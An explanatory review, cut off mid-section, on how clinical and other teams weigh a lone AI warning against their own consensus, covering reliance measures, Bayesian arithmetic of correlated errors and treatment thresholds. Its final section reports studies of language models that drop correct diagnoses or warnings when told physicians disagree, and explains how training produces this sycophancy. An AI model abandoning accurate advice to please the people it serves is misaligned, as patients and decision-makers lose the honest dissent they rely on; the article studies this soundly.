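# How human groups handle minority warnings from an AI advisor they cannot easily check

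## What counts as a minority warning from an AI advisor

A minority warning is an AI advisor's statement that a judgment shared by the human members of a group is wrong or dangerous. Such warnings can arise in hospital teams, screening panels, forecasting teams and other groups that make judgments together, which now often take advice from an AI system, among other sources. How the group responds matters little if somebody can look up the answer. It is harder when nobody can quickly establish who is right, because the group then has to decide how much a source it cannot check should count against people it knows.

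In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a urinary infection. After a dose of antibiotics, her temperature has come down and she wants to leave. A senior physician, a junior physician and a nurse have each seen her, and all three think she can go home. As the junior physician opens the discharge form, the hospital's AI system displays a warning that she is at high risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. She does not look septic, and another patient needs the bed.

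In research on advice, the "judge" receives the advice and answers for the final decision, and the "advisor" gives the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) apply these roles to AI in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Here three people share the judge's role, and the software is the advisor, with no power to admit or discharge anyone. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) count any information from a person, several people or an algorithm as advice, whether or not the source argues for it. A risk score shown on a screen without any supporting argument therefore qualifies.

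The consensus is the judgment the three clinicians share when the warning arrives, even if they did not reach it independently. If the nurse and the junior physician only went along with their senior, all three still agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The message is a warning because it contradicts this shared judgment on a point that matters. The software would have been supporting one side if the clinicians had already disagreed, and adding information if it had pointed out a missing blood test. Silence is not a warning, although a busy team may well read it as reassurance.

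### Why the group cannot check

Sometimes the team doesn't have time to check the warning. A blood culture would help, but bacteria take a day or more to grow, and the team must decide about the discharge now.

More time does not make up for a lack of expertise. If nobody on the night shift knows much about unusual presentations of sepsis, another hour of discussion will not supply that knowledge. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, argues that a clinician can easily check a spot the system marks on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the hypothesis. If it is right, a group that lacks the skill to find the correct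 answer will often lack the skill to recognise it too.

The group may also be unable to see the reasoning behind the warning. Many systems now attach an explanation, such as a list of the factors that raised the score or a paragraph of prose. But Sánchez points out that a program computes these explanations after the prediction, that they only approximate the model's own computation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. The clinicians know why they think the patient is well, but they don't have the same access to the advisor's reasons. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this imbalance among the proposed reasons why people give advice too little weight. That work concerns individuals, but the imbalance is presumably greater in a group that has just discussed a case, because each member has also heard the colleagues' reasons.

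Finally, the outcome may arrive late or never. If the patient goes home, it will take days to learn whether she develops sepsis, and she may go to another hospital. If the team admits and treats her and she stays well, nobody will find out whether the warning was false or the treatment worked. Late outcomes also make it hard to learn how good the advisor is. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, was running in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then studied 38,455 hospitalizations and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. According to Sánchez, this went unnoticed because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so don't see the system's whole record.

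People do not always check advice when they can. In one experiment that Skitka reported in *Automation*, an account of her research for NASA, students worked alone in a simplified flight simulator with a fallible automated aid and a set of gauges on the same screen. They knew the gauges were always accurate, but they still followed the aid in about four of the six cases in which it gave a false instruction.

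### Heeded, dismissed or mishandled

Suppose first that the group either accepts or rejects the warning outright, and that the truth eventually comes out. There are then four possible results, which Schemmer and colleagues have named.

| | The warning is right | The warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The group heeds it** | Correct AI reliance: the patient stays and gets treatment in time | Overreliance: the patient spends nights in hospital and takes drugs for nothing |
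| **The group dismisses it** | Underreliance: the patient goes home with developing sepsis | Correct self-reliance: the patient goes home and recovers |

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure reliance. Ten of them use a broader definition of overreliance, which includes any wrong final answer that matches wrong AI advice, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the AI did not change the person's mind. The narrower definition suits minority warnings because a warning exists only where the AI and the people disagree.

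Their method measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Of the cases in which people start out wrong and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which they switch to the AI's answer. Of the cases in which people start out right and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own answer. Someone who always chose correctly in these cases would score 1 on both.

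Self-reliance and AI reliance need to be read together. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people recruited online judged alone whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answers. Those who received no explanations scored 72% on self-reliance, which the researchers read as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But the same people scored only 30% on AI reliance, which means they gave way to correct advice 30% of the time and to incorrect advice 28% of the time. That looks much more like a general reluctance to change their answers than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

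The table also leaves out cases where neither side is fully right, which can happen with a diagnosis but not with a yes-or-no question. For example, if the group diagnoses a harmless infection and the software warns of sepsis, the patient may actually have a clot in the lung. The software is then wrong about the disease but right that she should not go home.

Groups can avoid choosing between acting on a warning and rejecting it. Suppose that on Monday the software gave another patient a low score, and the team wrote "sepsis score low" in the notes to justify discharge. On Thursday the same team dismisses a high score because the software "is always going off". The team cites the score only when it supports the team's own view, so the score never changes a decision. Clinicians may instead compromise by keeping the patient for two more hours without ordering tests or starting treatment, then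 sending her home. A compromise between two estimates of risk can make sense, but there is no midpoint between treating a patient and not treating her, and the two hours do nothing about either the possible sepsis or the shortage of beds. They may also agree to look at the question again in the morning without settling who will look or what would change their minds.

All of these are mishandling, which differs from overreliance and underreliance because it depends on how the group treats the warning rather than which side the group ends up on. A mishandled warning can still turn out well by luck. If the patient recovers at home, a tally of outcomes will count the decision as correct self-reliance, although nobody weighed the warning. Some common measures would even make the team that cites the AI selectively look better than it is. Raees and Papangelis describe one such measure, the agreement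 fraction, which is the percentage of decisions in which people agree with the AI. But delay is not always mishandling. A team that orders a quick blood test and names the person who will act on the result has used the hour to get information.

### Words for the causes, and a way to measure influence

Overreliance and underreliance are results. Researchers have separate names for the tendencies that may produce them.

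Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots, divided its effects into errors of commission and errors of omission. Clinicians who admit a patient because of a sepsis alert, without examining her again, risk an error of commission, while those who miss a septic patient because no alert appeared make an error of omission. Automation bias differs from overreliance. A team that accepts a true warning without examining the patient shows only automation bias, while a team that examines her thoroughly and still follows a false warning shows only overreliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, looks for the sources of the bias in technical design and organizations as well as in users.

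Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that in the best-known experiments on aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it more often than a human forecast. They complain that other researchers still cite these experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. They call their own finding algorithm appreciation, which is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person.

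Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation need not contradict each other. Studies of aversion usually test whether people prefer an algorithm to their own judgment, or to another person's, once they know its record. Studies of appreciation compare two outside advisors who give identical advice. A person can trust a machine more than a stranger and still trust her own judgment most. A clinician like this would show algorithm appreciation in the laboratory but still send a patient home despite an AI's warning.

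Much of this evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which a person gives a judgment, receives advice and then gives a final judgment. Because the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice, the experimenter can measure how far the advice moved it. The usual measure for numerical answers is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after hearing it:

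weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the clinicians estimate the risk of sepsis at 5%, the software estimates it at 45%, and the clinicians settle on 15%, the weight of advice is (15 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.25.

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it outright. Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational benchmark for two independent and well-meant estimates, since averaging usually cancels some of the error in each. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results and found average weights of 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. So people respond to an advisor's reputation, but they give advice from a doubtful advisor only slightly less weight than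 advice from an unremarkable one.

An average weight can mislead, however. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a caution from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that a mean of 0.3 suggests everybody moved about a third of the way toward the advice, when people may have responded quite differently from one another. The same mean would result if seven people in ten ignored the advice and three adopted it completely. For a decision such as a discharge, that second pattern is the greater concern, and researchers often use a simpler measure called the switch fraction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which applies these measures to language models, defines it as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. Neither measure shows whether people should have followed the advice.

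### Where the research comes from

Three fields have contributed most of these ideas, each with its own typical situation in mind.

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation human factors, the study of how crews work with their equipment. Researchers in that field typically study an operator monitoring a mostly reliable machine, and worry that the operator will stop checking it. The concept was later applied to medicine. Researchers on judgment and decision-making started with nearly the opposite worry, that people distrust algorithms. Logg and colleagues trace this idea to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that simple formulas predicted better than clinical experts and that the experts did not believe it. The same field developed the judge-advisor experiment, at first to study how people use advice from other people.

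In Solomon Asch's classic social psychology experiments, a person heard everyone else in the room give the same plainly wrong answer to an easy visual question, and on average went along with them in 37% of trials. Summarising later work in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) report that a dissenting minority can make a group deliberate more carefully, but the group may also ignore it or end up confused. They separate two reasons for conforming: people may think the others are more likely to be right, or they may want to avoid the social cost of standing apart. A clinician tempted to side with the software against colleagues has both reasons to stay quiet. But this research developed around human dissenters, who can take offence, lose standing or win over a friend informally, and it is an open question how much of it applies to a machine.

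The evidence about AI advice comes overwhelmingly from studies of individuals. Bailey and colleagues analysed 346 results and excluded another 12 from groups and 11 from pairs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 20 asked for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. The clinicians in the sepsis case had also made up their minds before they saw the AI's warning, but many real alerts appear before anyone has formed a view.

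Skitka wrote early on that virtually all research on automation bias had tested decision-makers working alone. She compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found that a second crew member did not reduce errors of either kind. Recent work on teams is still scarce. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. Teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Those teams could consult more than one AI, so the study did not always test a single AI disagreeing with everyone else.

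## How much weight a lone dissent deserves

Judging whether a group gave an AI's warning too little or too much weight requires knowing how much it deserved. Probability theory gives an answer for people who know how reliable everyone is and who calculate without mistakes. No real group is like that, but the calculation shows which facts should affect a group's judgment and by how much.

It rests on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a claim before some evidence arrives to its probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

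odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of the claim.

### Three people against one machine

Suppose three people each get 80% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question right. On one such question, all three say no, while an AI that gets 85% of them right says yes. Before anyone answered, the odds on yes were 1 to 1.

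If the true answer is yes, the AI had an 85% chance of saying so, and if it is no, a 15% chance. Its likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67. Each person who says no had a 20% chance of saying it if the answer is yes and an 80% chance if it is no, which makes a ratio of 1/4. If all the errors are independent, so that one party's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely, the ratios multiply:

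1 × 5.67 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.089

Odds of 0.089 to 1 mean the group has about an 8% chance of being wrong, so it should stand by its answer.

Now suppose the three people always make the same mistakes. Once one has said no, the other two add no information, so the factor of 1/4 applies only once. The odds become 5.67 / 4 = 1.42, or a probability of about 59%. The AI is now more likely to be right than the group, even though each person is as accurate as before.

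Real groups fall somewhere in between, and even a little shared error makes the AI's dissent much more likely to be right. If the three people judge as one in a tenth of cases and independently in the rest, the AI has a 22% chance of being right. If they judge as one in half of cases, the chance is 47%. Three independent people are all wrong together in only 0.8% of cases, so even rare shared mistakes account for most of the cases in which a unanimous group is wrong.

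### Why three people may count as one

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities become more reliable as groups grow, provided that each member is right more often than not and that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they can still all be influenced by the same witness reports, concepts and methods, or by the same hot and noisy room.

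Shared evidence may be the most important of these. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors who have all heard the same case respond to the truth only through the evidence. Adding jurors makes the verdict a better guide to what that evidence suggests, but if the evidence is misleading, it will mislead twelve people much as it misleads three. The clinicians in the sepsis case all saw the same fall in temperature, and if it fell for some reason other than recovery, that one fact misled all of them. Shared training works similarly, since people who learned the same signs of sepsis will tend to overlook the same unusual patient.

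Prior discussion is harder to assess. A group that deferred to its senior member holds one opinion, as accurate as the senior member's. But discussion may also let people pool things they noticed separately, in which case their verdict is still one opinion but a better one than any of them would have reached alone. If discussion raised the accuracy of that opinion from 80% to 90%, the AI's chance of being right in the example would fall from 59% to 39%. So a group that has talked should not count each member's agreement as a separate opinion, but it can reasonably ask whether the discussion brought out anything new.

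A panel of n members is worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI models judging the same items had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent. By the same formula, three people with that correlation would be worth about 1.7 votes.

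### When the AI and the group err together

The AI and the people often make errors on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everybody, but the calculations above treat their errors as independent. If the group, treated as a single judge, is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and the AI is wrong in 15, independent errors would make both wrong in 3 cases. The AI would then be right in 17 disagreements and the group in 12, which gives the earlier figure of 59% for the AI. If both are wrong in 10 cases instead, the AI is right in 10 disagreements and the group in 5, so the AI's share rises to 67%.

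The more the group's mistakes overlap with the AI's, the less often the two disagree, and the more likely it is that any disagreement favours the side that makes fewer mistakes overall, whether that is the group or the AI. Both are also wrong together more often, and in those cases the AI gives no warning and its agreement falsely reassures the group.

Data from real disagreements fit this pattern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions from people who worked separately without AI help, and took the most common answer of three people as a committee's verdict. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Claude Sonnet 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, only the AI would have been right on about 24% of questions, and only the committee on about 22%. The actual figures were 15.5% and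 12.7%, so when only one side was right, it was the AI 55% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for individuals. Across ten datasets, the AI correctly disagreed with a person's own judgment in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%, so it was right in about 62% of disagreements. The results of both studies are much closer to 59% than to 8%. But neither study looked at a group that had reached unanimity through discussion. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which people and models both make many mistakes, which brings each side's chance of being right in a disagreement closer to even.

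Economists have built formal models around a related quantity, the overlap in evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the best weights for a yes-or-no decision. The AI's opinion should get no weight if the human already has everything the AI used, and the human's should get none if the AI has everything the human has and more. These models are less useful for judging dissent because they assume that each side reads its evidence perfectly, so two parties with the same evidence can never disagree. In practice they can, as when a radiologist overlooks a shadow that an AI marks on the same X-ray, and the AI's opinion then deserves considerable weight.

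People who ignore the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays individually, with and without an AI's probabilities. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. A radiologist who has already seen a shadow may take an AI's 30% as further support, even though the AI assessed the same shadow and gave disease a lower probability than the radiologist did. In the model that best fit the data, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for theirs.

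### Rare conditions

So far, yes and no have started out equally likely. But most of the dangers that warning systems look for are rare, and a single accuracy figure is not enough for rare dangers. The calculation needs the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition), the sensitivity (the share of sick patients the AI warns about), and the specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not warn about).

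At a prevalence of 1%, 100 of 10,000 patients are sick and 9,900 are healthy. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% warns about 90 of the sick and 495 of the healthy. Its positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are correct, is therefore 90 / 585, or about 15%. Most of its warnings are wrong despite its high sensitivity and specificity, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones.

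Now suppose a human panel has already cleared the patient. The panel misses 20% of sick patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. A less careful panel misses 40% of the sick.

| Warnings counted | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the AI's warnings | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Those about patients cleared by a panel that misses 20% | 18 | 470 | 3.7% |
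| Those about patients cleared by a panel that misses 40% | 36 | 470 | 7.1% |

The odds form gives the same answer. The starting odds are 1/99. The warning multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the careful panel's clearance multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. The final odds are 0.038, which is a probability of 3.7%.

A minority warning belongs in the lower rows of the table. The overall 15% includes warnings about patients whom the panel also suspected, and those warnings are correct more often. The positive predictive value on a product sheet will therefore usually overstate how often the AI is right when everyone disagrees with it.

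The lower rows also assume independent errors, but here overlap can either raise or lower the share of minority warnings that are correct. If the careful panel misses all 10 of the sick patients whom the AI misses, it misses only 10 of those whom the AI catches, and the share drops to 2.1%. If instead half of the AI's false alarms concern healthy patients who also worry the panel, the panel unanimously rejects fewer false alarms, and the share rises to 6.8%. The panel misses only 20 sick patients, so even if the AI caught all of them, with no change in false alarms, only 4.1% of its minority warnings would be correct.

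When a disease is very rare, a flag is much stronger evidence if the doctor and the AI agree, as an example from Amin and colleagues shows. One person in a thousand has the disease, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient independently, it is 83.1%. On the same figures, if the AI flags a patient whom the doctor has cleared, the chance is about 2%.

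### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

A probability of 7% does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes differ in cost. If p is the probability that the warning is right, acting on it is better when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

and this rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the same formula and credit it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer.

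Because a missed problem is so much worse than a false alarm here, the group should act on the 7% warning, although such warnings are wrong about 13 times in 14. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, acting on a thousand of these warnings causes about 930 units, and ignoring them all causes about 1,420. The 3.7% warning, against the more careful panel, falls below the threshold for acting. The 8% warning from the first example is above it, so even three independent people who are very probably right should give way when the stakes are this lopsided. Alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which were right about 12% of the time, are also above the threshold, if one leaves aside the staff who already suspected sepsis and the effect of constant false alarms on attention.

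The harm from a miss is only the harm that acting would have prevented. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the harm is 95 for an untreated disease, 15 for a treated one, and 5 for treating a healthy person. Treatment prevents 80, so it is justified when the probability of disease is above 5 / (5 + 80), or 5.9%. Comparing 95 with 5 would put that threshold at 5%. The gap is larger when treatment works poorly, and if treatment would not help the patient at all, no probability of disease justifies it.

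Groups can also check a warning before deciding whether to act on it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replace the single threshold with two. Doctors should do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. Suppose a blood test catches 90% of sick patients, wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, and does a tenth as much harm as a false alarm. If misses are 20 times as harmful as false alarms, testing is worthwhile when the probability of illness is between about 1.1% and 28%. The test lowers the probability at which a warning merits a response from 4.8% to 1.1%, so the 3.7% warning now deserves a test.

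The test must be unlikely to repeat the mistakes of the panel or the AI, so asking the same colleagues to look again may add little. A second AI can also be a poor check. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic images. The models' successes and failures correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, but with people's at only 0.26 to 0.34. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

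These thresholds are based on what happens to the patient. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a single decision-maker who also cares how the decision looks, and who minds being wrong alone more than being wrong along with the AI. Such a person may follow the AI too readily. Suppose the decision-maker is right 75% of the time, one answer starts out 60% likely, and being wrong alone is two-thirds worse than being wrong with the AI. According to the paper's formulas, once the AI's accuracy passes about 73%, the decision-maker stops using their own judgment and copies the AI. The chance of a correct decision then drops from 78% to 73%, although the AI has improved. Someone who enjoys proving the AI wrong ignores it too often.

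### What the group would need to know

A group with a good record of its past disagreements with the AI could skip most of this arithmetic. The share of those disagreements in which the AI was right already reflects everyone's accuracy and the overlap between their errors. The group would then only need to estimate how bad it would be to heed a false warning or ignore a correct one.

Hardly any group has such a record. To build one, a group would have to follow up many patients, both those it treated and those it sent home. In the example above, 10,000 patients produce about 500 minority warnings, of which 18 or 36 are correct, depending on the panel. After the first 100 warnings, the group would expect about four or about seven correct ones, and chance could easily account for that difference. The record also goes out of date when the hospital updates the software, and it may not apply to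 other kinds of cases. Kong and colleagues estimated that people and AI models shared about 20% of the relevant evidence in mathematics questions, 4% in physics and almost none in moral reasoning.

For some questions, nobody knows the truth even afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive test, so they scored both the radiologists and the AI against the average opinion of five experienced specialists. That standard is sensible for most purposes but nearly circular for judging minority warnings, because an AI that correctly contradicted what all good radiologists believe would be scored as wrong.

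Without a record, the group has to estimate how much the two sources overlap, which is harder than estimating their accuracy. Amin and colleagues observe that making the best decision requires knowing when the sources tend to agree and which is more reliable in which circumstances, and that people in most real settings know neither.

The numbers also leave out the content of the warning. Kong and colleagues tested a rule that chose between a person's answer and an AI's using only the person's stated confidence and the AI's past accuracy on the question. The people in the data had answered alone before they saw the AI's response. With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the people, probably because they could read the AI's answer and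 judge its reasoning. A group that receives a specific, checkable reason, rather than only a risk score, has grounds to depart from the average record in either direction.

A group could at least discuss in advance how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, but Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on in practice. Colleagues who have never compared their thresholds can also mistake a disagreement about these harms for one about the facts. Suppose two clinicians accept that a warning has a 5% chance of being right. One thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 9% and she should dismiss the warning. The other thinks a miss is 50 times as bad, so his threshold is 2% and he should act. Further argument about the AI's accuracy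 will bring them to the same decision only if it moves the probability above 9% or below 2%.

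## Whether the AI voices its disagreement and keeps to it

The arithmetic so far assumes that the AI reports what its own analysis suggests. But many AI advisors are now language models, whose answers can change when they are told the group's opinion. In the sepsis case, a score calculated from temperature, pulse and blood results would be the same whatever the clinicians thought. Suppose the junior physician instead types the findings into a chat assistant and adds that everyone thinks the patient can go home. The assistant may agree, even though it would have named sepsis without that remark. It may mention sepsis as a remote possibility at the end of a reassuring reply. Or it may warn of sepsis and then drop the warning when she answers that three clinicians have examined the patient.

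Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with the people it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from experiments with no human participants, in which a few lines of text stand in for the people. These experiments can show how often a model would drop a warning, but not how a real group would behave.

### How training produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. In preference training, the next stage, people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers get a higher score, or reward, and the language model learns to agree.

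Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward. If the model agrees with a mistaken user in a share p of its answers before this stage, then

covariance = p(1 − p) × (average reward when it agrees − average reward when it does not)

If p is 40% and the average rewards are 0.6 for answers that agree and 0.5 for those that don't, the covariance is 0.024. Because it is positive, training will at first make agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps are common, and they derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase.

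OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to its widely used model GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened an existing reward that had held sycophancy in check.

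Preference training is probably not the main origin of sycophancy, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly published model families after each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two separate behaviours. Models deferred to a claim in the question as soon as they had learned to predict text, but they rarely dropped an answer they had already given until later training stages.

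Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open model lineages and found that the later stages of training largely determine which questions a model gives way on. Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore give way on different questions, so a hospital that has tested one still knows little about the other.

### What happens when people contradict a model

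*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the sepsis case. Three models answered 308 multiple-choice questions about common clinical cases. When a model answered correctly, the researchers told it that one physician, three unanimous physicians or the hospital's review committee disagreed, without giving a reason or naming another diagnosis. The table shows how often each model then abandoned its correct answer.

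| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

When the message also named a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave way to one physician in 1.4% of cases and to three physicians in 22.0%. A sentence claiming that a current guideline supported the original answer cut all these rates to 1.3% or less, even though the models never checked the guideline.

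Models also defer more often to senior people. In another of the experiments, GPT-4o followed a medical student's wrong answer in 5.9% of cases and a specialist's in 16.7%. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a similar result from EchoBench, a test using medical images, in which claiming to be a senior physician was the most effective way to make models reverse correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, reversed correct answers in 46% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 59%.

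A model can also drop its diagnosis without adopting the one people suggest. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without adding any symptoms. Nine models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. Counting only how often the models agreed with the patient would miss nearly half of the cases in which they dropped their original diagnosis.

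Other medical rates are much lower. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic responses in 7.0% of conversations with several turns and 2.5% of single exchanges, and one of its five models stayed below 1% in both. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, help explain why such figures differ. They replayed conversations with eleven leading models, with and without a line of pushback. The models that shifted most when the user stated the opposite opinion were generally not those that shifted most when the user only questioned the answer. The effect of both kinds of pushback was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's answers varied than on questions where it always gave the same answer. A group that consults an AI mainly about hard cases should therefore expect it to give way more often than the average across easy and hard questions.

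A model that changes its answer after a challenge is not always being sycophantic. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem after a challenge, and usually reached the right answer when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any calculation. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

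The experiments closest to Asch's show the model a unanimous majority before it answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen a word the model favoured less. With ten such participants, the models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they sometimes gave it unprompted. The increase was 24 to 30 points for words they had never given but whose meaning was fairly close, and zero for far-fetched words. This pattern is unhelpful for minority warnings because a mistake that three clinicians share is likely to be plausible.

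Models also conform more when they cannot check an answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) showed 23 openly available models the same wrong answer from four peers, described as other AI models. The models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on general multiple-choice questions but 71% on factual recall, where answers must be remembered rather than worked out.

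An AI may be more likely to keep to its disagreement if one member of the group supports it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), large models adopted the wrong answer of seven peers 7.1% of the time. This rate fell with each peer who took the model's side, reaching 0.3% with four allies. Small models barely changed until their allies approached a majority.

### When moving towards the group is sound

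An AI may be correct to change its answer when three physicians object. In the earlier example, where three independent people say no and the AI says yes, the AI has only about an 8% chance of being right. If its only task were to give the most probable answer, it should switch to no.

But the group knows its own opinion and needs to learn how the AI judged the case. If the AI switches to the group's answer, which is the one most likely to be right, and the group treats this agreement as independent, the group will put the chance of yes at 0.3% instead of 8%. That is below the earlier 4.8% threshold for acting, so the group will dismiss a danger it should have acted on.

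*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer under pushback that contains no new information from correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. A physician's opinion given without reasons falls between these cases, because it is evidence to an AI that has not examined the patient but gives the physician's own team no new information.

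An earlier forecasting experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback of such updating. In the second study of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 events from a public tournament. The researchers then gave each model the median human forecast and invited it to revise its own, reminding it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong. The median came from many separate forecasters, not from a group that had agreed on an answer.

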